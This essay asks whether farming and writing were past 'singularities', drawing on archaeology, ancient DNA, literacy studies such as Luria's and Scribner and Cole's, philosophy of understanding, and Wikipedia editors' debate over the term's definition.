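Archaeologists used to think that domestication went much faster. *Human-Plant Coevolution* recounts that early finds from the Fertile Crescent seemed to show a rapid change, driven by people choosing the plants they wanted, but a richer record later suggested that it took thousands of years. Some researchers have put the change at as little as 100 to 200 years, or four to eight generations. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* cites simulations suggesting this is possible in principle, since harvesting rice with sickles removes shattering within two centuries, but the plant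 remains show a process of almost five thousand years. It may have taken longer because early growers sowed grain from the wrong part of the harvest or let their crop cross with wild rice nearby.

The dispute isn't over. *When half is more than the whole* argues that researchers should reconsider how they interpret shattering and non-shattering remains, and that seeds grew larger because people improved crops that were already domesticated. If so, the case for slow change is much weaker. The evidence for a thousand years of villages without tilled fields would still stand, because it comes from weeds. Even if a crop stopped shattering within four generations, this might not have changed the grower's daily work much, since he would still have been cutting the same stand of barley, with less grain left on the ground.

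Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) write in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* that the communities who first managed wild plants could not have fully anticipated where it would lead. Deliberate selection probably mattered more later, when people who already farmed began growing weeds such as rye as crops, and those plants changed faster. The people who began farming could not have foreseen its full results, even though each season could have been much like the last.

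### At least eleven beginnings

Larson and colleagues count at least eleven regions where farming began independently. Most domestication falls into two periods, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. In China, according to *Unravelling domestication*, two kinds of millet had begun adapting to human-shaped land by 6,500 years ago, and rice around 6,000 years ago. The "agriculture Singularity" on DeLong's list therefore covers at least eleven separate beginnings, some of them thousands of years apart.

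Farming brought a large change in the places where people developed it independently, but whether that change was fast depends on the comparison. Humans lived by foraging for more than 95 per cent of the past 200,000 years. Even if domestication took 4,000 years, that is only 2 per cent of the same period, so it was quick relative to the history of the species. Probably few people, if any, experienced it as a sudden change. Someone who grew up moving between camps and grew old in one of the first villages would have seen a great change in their own lifetime, but they probably ate wild cereals rather than farmed ones.

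### Where farmers moved in

Migrants brought farming to much of Europe. Archaeologists had long debated whether European foragers learned to farm from their neighbours or farmers moved in. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* describes how ancient DNA shifted the debate decisively towards migration. The first farmers of central Europe were genetically quite different from the foragers there, and later work traced their ancestry to western Anatolia and the Aegean. Farmers began to spread from that region about 8,600 years ago.

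Farming spread slowly across Europe. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, which reports 317 ancient genomes, finds a boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, farming came with a large shift from local forager to Anatolian farmer ancestry, around 8,700 years ago in the Balkans and around 5,900 years ago in Denmark. Farming took about 2,800 years, or 112 generations, to spread some 1,500 kilometres, an average of about half a kilometre a year.

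In a single valley, though, the change could have happened within a lifetime. A forager's child might have seen strangers clear the woods, build houses and bring in cattle, which none of the child's grandparents could remember happening before. Farming could have spread through many such arrivals, with long pauses between them, and still have averaged half a kilometre a year.

We can't learn from genomes how this felt, but they suggest that in many places the foragers' way of life didn't end at once. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* estimates that the mixed population had about 80 per cent farmer and 20 per cent forager ancestry, with the forager share rising over time as farming groups absorbed their neighbours. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* reaches a compatible result. If only migrants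 and their descendants had farmed, they would have completely replaced the foragers' ancestry. They didn't, so some foragers or their children must have joined them. Where the two groups lived side by side for centuries, a child born midway through that period would have found both ways of life ordinary.

Europe offers the best evidence that farming was a sudden change for the first foragers in each district to meet farmers. But these foragers met a foreign society that had developed elsewhere over thousands of years. The newcomers had grown up with fields and herds, so farming was not a sudden change for them. If the shock to the foragers makes farming a singularity, many invasions should count as singularities too.

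### Seals, tokens and the first signs

Writing in Mesopotamia grew out of bookkeeping. The earliest script there, proto-cuneiform, appears on clay tablets from the city of Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq. Nearly all the tablets are accounts, and most of the rest are lists of words. People in the region had been keeping track of goods with clay for a very long time:

| Approximate date | New practice | Generations since the previous step |
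|---|---|---|
| 7500 BC | Small clay tokens in simple shapes | |
| 6200 BC | Officials press carved stamp seals into clay | 50 |
| 3500 BC | Cylinder seals, clay balls holding tokens, tablets with only numbers | 110 |
| 3300 BC | Proto-cuneiform tablets | 8 |
| 2600 BC | Hymns, proverbs and other connected texts | 28 |

Scholars disagree about how far the tokens led to writing. In *Tokens and Writing*, the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argues that plain cones, spheres and discs stood for measures of grain. By about 3300 BC, in her account, more elaborate tokens stood for particular goods, such as a sheep, a jar of oil or a garment. She says accountants sealed tokens inside hollow clay balls and marked the contents on the outside, because nobody could see in. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, so flat tablets replaced the balls, and the signs on the tablets began as pictures of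 tokens. The theory has spread widely through teaching material such as Utah State University's *The Origins and Invention of Writing*, which traces writing mainly to accounting and gives Schmandt-Besserat much of the credit for showing this.

Zimansky (1993) tested the proposed link between elaborate tokens and word signs by entering Schmandt-Besserat's catalogue of more than 7,000 tokens into a database and counting them. Livestock are common in later cuneiform accounts, but the catalogue contained fifteen "sheep" tokens, only four of them dated to the fourth millennium BC or earlier, and one "cow". It also contained sixty "nails" and 136 examples of a token that supposedly meant a unit of work. More than half of the detailed types occurred once or not at all. Zimansky concluded that these numbers virtually disprove the link, and that people in different times and places more likely made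 the few shapes that are easy to make in clay and used them to count whatever they liked.

Surviving objects never match exactly what people once used, but it is very unlikely that so many counters for sheep were lost by chance. Zimansky's figures don't refute the simpler idea that people put counters in clay balls and wrote tablets with only numbers before they added pictures.

The dispute affects how suddenly writing seems to have arrived. If Schmandt-Besserat is right, the first tablets were a small last step in a system that had lasted more than 4,000 years, or about 170 generations. If Zimansky is right, no such continuous system existed, and the signs for words have a much shorter history.

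Some of that history comes from seals, where a few designs in use before about 3400 BC closely resemble later signs. The clearest are a fringed cloth and a vessel in a net, which appear in scenes of people making, carrying and presenting goods. Officials pressed these seals into clay balls and number tablets, and similar shapes later appear as signs in accounts of textiles and vessels. A building front with a pole or flag also looks much like the signs for a house and for a god's emblem. Scribes therefore seem to have taken some of their signs from pictures that administrators already used to track the same goods.

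Scholars disagree about, or don't know, what more than half of proto-cuneiform's roughly 800 signs depict. Most of the signs have no known forerunner among tokens or seals, so the script could have been invented quickly. The earliest tablets from Uruk also look so alike that most specialists think the script developed rapidly, perhaps within a few generations. The dates aren't precise enough to show whether one person could have seen it happen. Since the 1980s, specialists have moved the start of the earliest tablets from about 3100 BC to as early as 3350 BC, a shift of up to ten generations.

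### From accounts to speech

The first Mesopotamian scribes could record how many jars an official had received, but they could not write down speech. Proto-cuneiform had signs for numbers, goods and offices but hardly any for sounds, so scholars still argue about which language its users spoke. One way to write sounds is the rebus, in which a picture stands for another word that sounds the same, as if an English speaker drew a bee and a leaf for "belief". Mesopotamian scribes did not write connected texts until about 2600 BC, some 700 years after the first tablets, and even then they left readers to supply many grammatical endings. Egyptian scribes began writing sounds sooner, and by around 3200 BC they were using some signs for sounds in the names of places and important people.

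Historians' rough estimates usually put literacy in ancient Mesopotamia and Egypt at a few per cent. Around 1820 only about one adult in eight worldwide could read, and most could not until well into the twentieth century, more than 200 generations after the first tablets at Uruk. Writing still affected people who couldn't read, through rations, debts and taxes. But a labourer at Uruk could have drawn barley from a store both before and after the clerks began to write, and officials had been sealing storeroom doors with clay for as long as anyone could remember.

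People may well have invented the first written signs quickly, but much of writing's large effect came only after scribes could record speech and many more people could read. If anyone experienced the invention as a sudden break, it was probably clerks who had trained with seals and counters and then had to memorise several hundred signs in middle age.

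## Whether earlier people could have understood farming and writing

Farming and writing both came so slowly that few people can have experienced either as a break. But a visitor who skipped the centuries in between would have met the whole change at once, and the two senses of "singularity" disagree most about whether such a visitor could have understood it. In the general sense, farming and writing count as singularities because a Palaeolithic forager could not have understood the societies that grew out of them. Vinge held that people from the past could understand a later human society once somebody explained it, but his example, Mark Twain, already lived in a society with farming and writing.

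Suppose instead that the visitor is a forager from 15,000 years ago who walks into Uruk in 3000 BC. Both sides can agree that she could not have foreseen the city and would find it unfamiliar. They disagree about whether some part of life there would have stayed beyond her ability to understand, even with a long stay and patient neighbours.

Nobody can directly test whether earlier people could have understood farming and writing. The closest evidence comes from foragers who lived near farmers or moved to a city, people who encountered writing without having any of their own, and adults who never learned to read and explained their reasoning to psychologists. Nearly all of them lived in recent centuries, so this evidence applies to the Palaeolithic only if human minds were much the same then.

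### Foragers who lived beside farmers

The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt and gather near farmers and herders, and they trade honey and meat for maize, tobacco and iron. Governments have tried several times to settle them on farms, but most of the Hadza they moved soon went back to foraging.

In the Kalahari in the 1960s, the anthropologist Richard Lee asked a !Kung man why he had not taken up farming like his neighbours. The man saw no reason to plant when there were "so many mongongo nuts in the world". He could judge that planting was not worth the effort only because he knew roughly what it involved. Edwin Wilmsen and other anthropologists have since argued that Kalahari foragers were much less isolated than Lee supposed, and that many had kept cattle or worked for cattle owners. If so, they are a poorer model of Palaeolithic life, but they understood their neighbours' way of living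 even better.

Aboriginal people at the northern tip of Australia traded with Torres Strait Islanders who grew yams, taro and bananas, but mostly didn't take up gardening themselves. People in several parts of Australia did, however, replant the tops of yams so that they would grow again. Similarly, in prehistoric Europe, farmers reached northern Germany more than a thousand years before anyone farmed in Denmark, and for part of that time Danish hunters and fishers imported the farmers' stone axes.

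Foragers who traded with farmers for generations probably understood farming, even if they chose not to farm. They were well able to grow food, but it often seemed not worth the trouble. However, the farmers in these cases mostly lived in small settlements, and a forager who understood a neighbour's yam patch could still have been confused by a city's strangers, offices and debts.

The closest real case to a forager arriving in a city is that of Ishi, the last survivor of the Yahi, a foraging people of northern California. In 1911, when he was about fifty, he walked out of the hills near Oroville. Anthropologists took him to San Francisco, where he lived in the university's museum until he died of tuberculosis in 1916. According to Theodora Kroeber's *Ishi in Two Worlds* (1961), he learned several hundred words of English, worked as a janitor's assistant, rode the streetcars and did his own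 shopping. Crowds impressed him more than tall buildings did, and when his hosts took him to see the ocean, he stared at the crowd on the beach.

This fits the idea that a forager would find a city's strangers harder to take in than its tools. The strangers astonished Ishi, but within months he could find his way around among them. However, he is only one man, and he had devoted teachers. Settlers had been hunting the Yahi for decades, so he already knew of metal, glass and flour. Many San Franciscans would have struggled to explain banks or elections, and we don't know what Ishi made of them.

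### The case that writing changes thought

The doubt about farming is whether an outsider could learn enough to understand it. Writing raises a more serious doubt because it may change how people think, so a forager might lack the kind of thinking needed to follow an explanation of it. Olson, in *language literacy mind*, uses the term "literacy hypothesis" for the general claim that much of the change in how people think and organise themselves comes from changes in how they communicate, especially the invention of writing.

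The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963). They begin by arguing that a society without writing keeps only what people go on repeating, and that people tend to repeat what is useful now. The Tiv of Nigeria used to settle court cases by citing genealogies about twelve generations deep, so British officials wrote these down. Forty years later the officials were still relying on their lists, but the Tiv said the lists were wrong. The Tiv had been adjusting the genealogies to fit new relations between living families, and saw no contradiction because they had no records of their own to check. In the story people told around 1900, the founder of the Gonja state in Ghana had seven sons, matching the seven divisions that could then supply its ruler. Sixty years later, after two of the divisions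 had disappeared, he had five sons in the story.

Once people write such things down, the old version survives beside the new one. Readers notice that the two disagree and begin to separate history from myth. They come to doubt other inherited beliefs and look for ways to test one explanation against another. They can also break a written argument into its parts. Goody and Watt conclude that the syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises, is "clearly dependent upon writing".

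This claim is weaker than it may appear. Goody and Watt reject the idea that people without writing have a "primitive" mind. They say the earliest scripts were hard to master and had limited effects, and that the change came when the alphabet spread among the Greeks from the seventh century BC. That was more than two thousand years after the first tablets at Uruk, so our visitor would have found hardly anyone there thinking in the new way. They also admit they cannot tell whether the alphabet caused the Greeks' achievements or was only necessary for them.

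Even the Tiv understood the written lists well enough to dispute them. According to Goody and Watt, neither side realised that the genealogies had to keep changing to serve their purpose. Literacy therefore did not give the officials a better understanding of the Tiv than the Tiv had of the written lists.

Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), which describes what he calls primary orality, the condition of people who know nothing of writing. Without writing, a thought has to be memorable or it is lost, so these people think in proverbs, stock phrases, repetitions and stories about human action. They have no neutral lists and little interest in definitions. They learn a great deal, but in Ong's view they don't study, because long analysis needs a text to go back to.

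Ong says that one kind of precise visual description is "beyond the capacity of the oral mind", but he also says that a person can "walk away from it into literacy". If learning to read removes the limit, then the limit belongs to a way of thinking that people, unlike goldfish, can leave behind. It would therefore not be the strictest grade of incomprehensibility.

### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

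Some of Ong's best evidence comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who led expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s. The government was collectivising farms and opening schools there, so he could compare people whose lives had changed by different amounts. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes five groups. Two of them, secluded village women and peasants, could not read and took no part in the new economy. The others were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers who had taken brief courses, and students at a teachers' school. His team talked to people in tea houses and around campfires, presenting the tasks as riddles in sessions that lasted at least half a day.

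One task was to say which things belonged together. The team showed Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who could not read, drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. He wanted to keep all four. When they pointed out that three were tools, he agreed, but said that without wood there would be nothing to build. Rakmat evidently knew what "tool" meant, but saw no point in sorting things that way.

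Another task used syllogisms. Some dealt with familiar things in a new place. For example, cotton needs heat and dry weather, and England is cold and damp, so can cotton grow there? Others dealt with things nobody present had seen. In the best-known one, people heard that all bears are white in the snowy far north and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and then had to say what colour the bears are there. Luria first had people repeat the problem, because he feared they might forget or alter part of it. Many who could not read did alter it, either by repeating the premises as separate statements or by turning them into questions.

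When asked the question about bears, a 37-year-old villager said he had seen a black one and no others. Pressed further, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." He would have believed a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it. A young Uzbek listening nearby then gave the expected answer. Others who could not read also refused to answer the question about bears, though after a long discussion some answered the one about cotton by saying what followed from the interviewer's words. The educated subjects answered both kinds of question immediately.

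Luria found that these villagers made excellent judgements about matters they knew and drew all the conclusions that followed. He thought they lacked the habit of accepting a premise from a stranger and reasoning from that alone.

The villager's refusal can be read as a deduction. *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998), a review of such research, reports this argument from a scholar named Moore. If the man could say what colour the bears were, he would have seen them. He has not seen them, so he cannot say. This has the valid form "if p, then q; not q; therefore not p". The review also favours the idea that a syllogism is a genre with its own rules, as a riddle is. On this view, people learn at school to ignore everything except the premises, and without schooling they see no reason to. Even educated people sometimes answer from experience, as two of fourteen adults with at least secondary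 education did in a Russian experiment that the review describes.

A simple change in instructions gives the strongest evidence that the difficulty is unfamiliarity. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* gave reasoning problems to adults who could not read and had never been to school, and to others with a little schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on what they knew of the world, as Luria's villagers had. When told to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. Nobody had taught them to read in between, so they must already have been able to reason this way and needed only to know that the task called for it.

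Another weakness of Luria's study as evidence about writing is that the people who could read differed from the others in many other ways. They had attended classes, planned harvests and debated at meetings, and any of these might have accustomed them to strangers' hypothetical questions.

### The Vai

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied reading apart from school among the Vai of Liberia, who had invented a script with a character for each syllable about 150 years earlier. The Vai passed it on without schools or professional teachers, and between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read it. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, notes that Scribner and Cole had Luria's expedition in mind when they planned their fieldwork, which ran from 1973 to 1978. They gave the main results in an article, *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978),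 and published the full study as *The Psychology of Literacy* in 1981.

Scribner and Cole first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those others had used to argue that literacy makes thought more abstract. People with more schooling did better, but readers of the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all. Scribner and Cole next tested whether reading makes people better at thinking about language, such as defining words or explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. They found small gains on some tasks and none on others, and a person who did well on one task was no more likely to do well on the rest.

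After a year of this, Scribner and Cole changed their approach and started from what the Vai used writing for. The most common use was letters, and readers of the script sent and received between one and forty a month. A letter has to make sense to someone who can't ask questions, so Scribner and Cole taught people a simple racing game on a striped board, took the board away, and had them explain the game to someone who did not know it. Readers of the script did far better than others, both in person and when dictating a letter. They usually began by saying what sort of game it was, just as one farmer said that in a letter you must first make the person understand that you are informing him.

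Reading the Vai script also takes listening skill. The script doesn't mark tone, which changes the meaning of words, or put spaces between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. When Scribner and Cole played recorded sentences broken into syllables, advanced readers understood them better than anyone else, but readers had no advantage when the breaks fell between words.

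Reading had therefore given the Vai particular skills, closely tied to how they used it. On every task, including those where readers did best, some people who could not read scored just as well. This is hard to reconcile with a deep divide between literate and oral minds.

Defenders of the literacy hypothesis can reply that Vai writing was a poor test. Most readers used it for letters and accounts, and had no large body of books to compare and criticise. Scribner and Cole partly accept this. They expected broader skills where people put writing to more varied uses, and they warned against confusing what literacy did over history with what it does for one person. Goody and Watt could therefore still be right that a literate tradition changes what a society can find out. But our visitor only needs to learn what her neighbours already know, which doesn't require her to invent Greek logic.

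Reading does change some abilities a great deal. Kurvers (2017), in *Situated learning and logic*, reports a test by Reis and Castro-Caldas in which people repeated words they heard. Those who could not read repeated 92 per cent of real words correctly but only 33 per cent of made-up ones, against 98 and 99 per cent for those who could. People who can't read have less practice in hearing speech as sounds apart from meaning, but this wouldn't stop anyone from understanding a contract read aloud to them.

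Schooling doesn't fully explain Luria's results either. Glozman (2018), in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, repeated some of his tests with thirty people in Kamchatka, in the Russian far east, all of whom had been to primary school. Some of the ten nomadic herders still grouped things as Rakmat had. One put a hat with a man and a dog, because men wear hats made from dogs. The paper reports this kind of grouping in 25 per cent of the herders and none of the villagers. The sample is tiny, and 25 per cent can't be exact for a group of ten, but the result suggests that people sort things in whatever way their work requires.

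### People who met writing without having it

We can consider writing separately from farming by looking at the Cherokee of the early nineteenth century. They had farmed for centuries but had no script for their own language, although they had long dealt with settlers who could read.

Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, began working on a writing system for Cherokee in about 1809. He knew from the settlers' letters that marks on paper could record speech, but not how. He first tried to give every word its own sign, but gave up because there were too many. He then noticed that Cherokee words are built from a limited set of syllables, and by 1821 he had a sign for each of them, 86 in all. By traditional accounts, his neighbours suspected a trick or witchcraft, so he and his young daughter showed that the system worked by reading each other's messages when they were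 apart.

Sequoyah's Cherokee script spread very quickly, mostly because people taught each other. Missionaries reported that Cherokee speakers could learn it in days or weeks. By 1828 the Cherokee had a newspaper printed partly in the script, and an 1835 census found that roughly half of households had a member who could read it. Sequoyah had worked out the script from little more than the knowledge that writing was possible, and most of its first readers had grown up without a written language of their own, so writing was not beyond the capacity of people raised on speech alone.

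Sequoyah knew that writing existed, which no Palaeolithic forager did. His case is good evidence about whether earlier people could have understood writing, since a visitor to Uruk would also see people using it, but poor evidence about whether they could have foreseen it. The Vai inventors were in a similar position, because traders had brought Arabic and European writing to their coast. The two cases may not be wholly independent, as some historians have suggested that a Cherokee settler in Liberia brought news of Sequoyah's success.

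Claude Lévi-Strauss describes a shorter meeting in *Tristes Tropiques* (1955). In Brazil in 1938 he handed out paper and pencils to the Nambikwara, who foraged for much of the year and had no writing. Most drew wavy lines and soon lost interest. Their chief asked for a pad, filled it with similar lines, and then pretended to read from a sheet of them, as if checking a list, while he handed out gifts. He could not write, but within days he had seen that writing helps people keep track of what they owe each other and gives authority to whoever can read it, as it did at Uruk.

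Even in the passage about "deadly signs" that DeLong quotes from Homer, nobody finds it odd when the king of Lycia, after feasting Bellerophon for nine days, asks on the tenth what token he has brought.

### Adults, infants and changing brains

If the visitor had arrived as a newborn instead of an adult and grown up in Uruk, she would have had no earlier way of life to get past, and would have learned the language and customs as other children did. If the infant learned everything and the adult never did, the obstacle would be the adult's age and upbringing. If both failed, the obstacle would be the kind of mind they had, as it is for a goldfish, which fails even if it has lived in the house since it hatched.

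The general definition refers to people who lived before the change, most of whom were adults or soon would be. A defender could therefore count a change as a singularity if only children could adapt to it. That would be a real barrier, though a much lower one than Vinge's. But it is hard to find anything in an early city that only a child could have learned, except perhaps a perfect accent. Ishi was about fifty when he learned to live in San Francisco, and many of the Cherokee who learned to read were adults.

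All this assumes that a Palaeolithic infant had much the same mental capacity as a modern one. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Skulls as large as ours go back some 300,000 years. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found that the rounded shape of the modern human braincase came later and reached its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, still well before farming. Some living populations began to separate from the rest more than 100,000 years ago, and children from all of them learn to read when taught. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the capacity.

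People can't have evolved specifically to read, because there has been too little time. Most adults two centuries ago could not read, and most of their descendants now can. The parts of the brain people use for reading must have evolved for other purposes.

Evolution hasn't stopped, however. Akbari, Reich and colleagues compared ancient and modern DNA from western Eurasia and report that over the past ten thousand years selection favoured some genetic variants now associated with more years of schooling. But researchers found those associations in people who attended modern schools, and nobody knows how the variants affected foragers. Researchers disagree even about whether the brain has changed size. DeSilva and colleagues (2021) argued that it shrank about 3,000 years ago, but Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such change.

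Memory and attention don't fossilise, so nobody can rule out modest differences between Palaeolithic people and us. But a modest difference in the average would matter little here, because Uruk surely had slow learners who managed to live with farming and writing.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

If foragers could have understood farming and writing, neither counts as a singularity under the strictest version of the general definition. Vinge's argument also requires that something in the future could be beyond our capacity to understand, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could be.

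In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who could in principle understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument comes from computing. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in this sense, and that people can also keep creating new explanations without limit. If he is right, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with tools, as we already have with paper.

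The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a program to understanding it. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every instruction in a chess program and learn nothing about chess. Deutsch can answer that understanding is something a brain computes, so if any mind can do it, ours could too with enough extra memory. But a person might need so much extra memory that it would be unclear whether the original person is the one who understands. Moravec faced the same difficulty when he proposed to grow along with the machines.

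The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to anything that its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't. Human minds are also products of evolution, so McGinn sees no reason why another kind of mind couldn't grasp things that people can't.

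His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He supposes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he argues that we can't find this property through introspection, because we observe consciousness that way and not the brain. Studying the brain doesn't help either, since we perceive only matter arranged in space, and anything we infer to explain that will be more of the same kind. He concludes that we will probably never understand the property, although another kind of mind might find it quite ordinary.

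The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn's animals are a bad comparison. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, so they may be able to understand an answer. Hanson similarly relied on language in his reply to Vinge about goldfish. Neither argument settles the matter, because there may be questions we can't ask, and we couldn't give an example of one.

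The disagreement between Deutsch and McGinn doesn't affect whether earlier people could have understood farming and writing. If Deutsch is right, any person, including a forager, has the capacity to understand any society that people have built. McGinn thinks that what a mind can grasp depends on what kind of mind it is, but the forager and the scribe had the same kind. His own example, consciousness, doesn't support counting farming as a singularity, because the scribe couldn't explain consciousness either.

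McGinn's view supports Vinge's distinction between past inventions and a superhuman mind, which might know things that no human could learn. If Deutsch is right, there is no such distinction, because a superhuman machine would only think faster and have a bigger memory. Its world would be unfamiliar to us in the way that Uruk would have been to the forager.

But Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand in principle, and people have limited time. An explanation that took ten thousand years to follow would be within human capacity by his standard but useless to anyone alive. A fast enough machine might produce explanations that long. Nothing in Uruk took nearly so long to learn. A child there would have known how to behave in the city by the age of twelve, and a trainee scribe could learn the signs in a few years.

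## How Wikipedia's editors argued over the definition

Wikipedia's rules allow its volunteer editors only to report what others have published, so they can't decide for themselves in its articles whether farming or writing was a singularity. In January 2006, two editors disagreed about the article "Technological singularity". One held that the term has two levels of meaning, a general one and the transhumanist one, and that farming and writing could be past singularities in the general sense. The other replied that no notable source used the word that way.

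Wikipedia's editors argued over the definition on the article's talk page, where they discuss changes. Wikipedia keeps past discussions and versions of its articles, so we can see how the choice of meaning affected what readers found when they looked up the term.

### Original research and due weight

Wikipedia's rule against original research forbids editors to add facts or ideas that no reliable source has published. It also forbids synthesis, which means combining statements from several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose one book defines a singularity as a change that leaves society incomprehensible to earlier people, and another argues that a forager could not have understood the cities that farming made possible. An editor could report both claims but could not add that farming was a singularity, even if that followed from them, until a reliable source had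 published that conclusion.

Under the rule on due weight, editors are supposed to decide how much space a published view gets by how prominent it is in reliable sources, not by how good they think the arguments for it are. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, it should be easy to name prominent people who do. If hardly anyone holds it, Wikipedia should generally leave it out, whether or not it is true.

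An editor can apply both rules without having an opinion about farming. This makes sense for an encyclopedia whose editors are mostly strangers and can't check each other's expertise. It also means the result of the dispute is evidence about what people had published by 2006, but hardly any evidence about whether singularities have happened before.

Six months earlier, in July 2005, an editor had removed a related claim from the article, an unsourced criticism that singularities constantly recur. The passage did cite an 1854 article in *Harper's Bazaar*, but there can be no such article, because the magazine's first issue came out in November 1867. Its publisher had been producing *Harper's New Monthly* since 1850, so whoever wrote the passage may have confused the two magazines.

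Correcting the reference would not have helped much. Nobody was writing about technological singularities in 1854, so an article from that year could show at most that people then found change bewildering. An editor who called this an earlier singularity would have been doing original research. The criticism is reasonable, though, and Szabo later made much the same point when he called the stock market a "rolling singularity". An editor could now restore the criticism and attribute it to Szabo, if other editors accepted his blog as a source.

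### The arguments for a wider meaning

One argument for the general sense was that the word "singularity" is older than transhumanism. This is true if transhumanism means the organised movement, which took shape in the late 1980s. (The biologist Julian Huxley had published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957, a year before Ulam's article.) But Vinge wrote his column for *Omni* in 1983, so the narrow meaning is also older than the organised movement.

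A word's earlier meaning is also a poor guide to what an article about it should cover. Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, but few readers would want an article on computers to begin with that meaning. The argument does show that transhumanists have no exclusive claim to the word, and that a history of the term has to start with uses that came before them.

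The editors' discussion also touched on search rankings. The way most of the top results use a term can suggest what people mean by it, but this evidence is circular when Wikipedia's own article is near the top. Other websites copy the article's text, and people who learn the word from it go on to use it in the same way, so the rankings partly reflect what Wikipedia's editors wrote.

This is a sound objection to the method, but Wikipedia can't have influenced anything written before it began in January 2001. Vinge's column uses the narrow meaning, as does his 1993 essay, which also appeared, slightly changed, in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Stiegler's 1989 story uses a wider meaning, but for a time in the future. The early evidence therefore supports the second editor, and it doesn't depend on search engines.

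Another argument was that readers learn best when an article goes from the general to the specific. That may be true of some subjects, although people also learn a great deal from seeing an example before the rule. An article on revolutions can sensibly define them before discussing the French Revolution, because the French Revolution is an example of one.

A superhuman machine need not make society incomprehensible, so it would be false to introduce one meaning of "singularity" as a special case of the other. Giving the general meaning before the specific one works better in a dictionary, which has to cover every use of a word, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction uses that order. An encyclopedia article is normally about one thing. When a word such as "mercury" has two unrelated meanings, Wikipedia gives each its own article.

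### "Life imitates Wikipedia"

The most unusual argument, summed up in the discussion as "Life imitates Wikipedia", was that a mistake in the article might become permanent because people would learn the term's meaning from it.

In 2008 an American student added a nickname he had made up as a joke, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers and a university-press book later used the name, and Wikipedia's editors could then cite them as sources for it. Wikipedia's rules now warn against sources that take their information from Wikipedia, but an editor can't always tell which ones do.

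Something similar may have happened to the singularity. IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* describes a scenario in which technological growth "becomes uncontrollable and irreversible" and leads to unpredictable changes to human civilisation. Wikipedia's opening in 2025 was very similar. Either could have copied the other, or both could have taken the words from somewhere else.

One blogger recommended Wikipedia's entry without adopting its meaning. A 2015 post on Fabius Maximus lists fire, farming and writing as past singularities and refers readers to the entry to learn more. A few months earlier, in September 2014, the entry opened by defining the singularity as the emergence of superintelligence, a definition that would rule out every item on the post's list.

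It is also unclear what would count as a permanent mistake about a word's meaning. A false date for the invention of writing would still be false if everyone believed it, but if everyone came to use "singularity" only for superhuman intelligence, that would be what the word meant. People would lose a convenient word for the other idea, and perhaps some understanding of older texts that used it differently.

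### Whether Ulam coined a term

The editors also disagreed about the sentence in which Ulam recalls his conversation with von Neumann. One suggestion was that Ulam may have been using "singularity" in its ordinary sense, not as a special term. English speakers have used the word for centuries to mean something unique or odd, and perhaps Ulam meant only that some unique event seemed to be coming.

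Ulam's wording makes it unlikely that he meant only "a unique event", since he would then have had no reason to add "essential". "Essential singularity" is a standard phrase in the mathematics of complex functions, and Ulam was a mathematician writing for other mathematicians. For example, the function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero. Its value is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1, so two points very close to zero can give very different values.

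The next page of Ulam's article supports the mathematical reading. Ulam says that von Neumann liked to comment on history "with a mathematician's formulation", and that his great knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. For example, the sum 1 + x + x² + x³ + … has a finite value only when x is between −1 and 1. Within that range it equals 1/(1 − x), a formula that also gives values outside the range, except at x = 1, where it has a singularity. Ulam doesn't connect the two metaphors, but they fit together well, because if von Neumann forecast events by continuing a curve, a singularity was a point where he could not continue it.

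The phrase was not careless, although Ulam said he had written his first draft in haste. The singularity sentence appears in the draft he sent to Oppenheimer in December 1957. Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word", but Ulam went on revising. In the paragraph before the sentence, he changed von Neumann's admiration for other mathematicians' powers of "divination" to "intuition", and "analytic prolongation" to "analytic continuation", but he left the singularity sentence unchanged.

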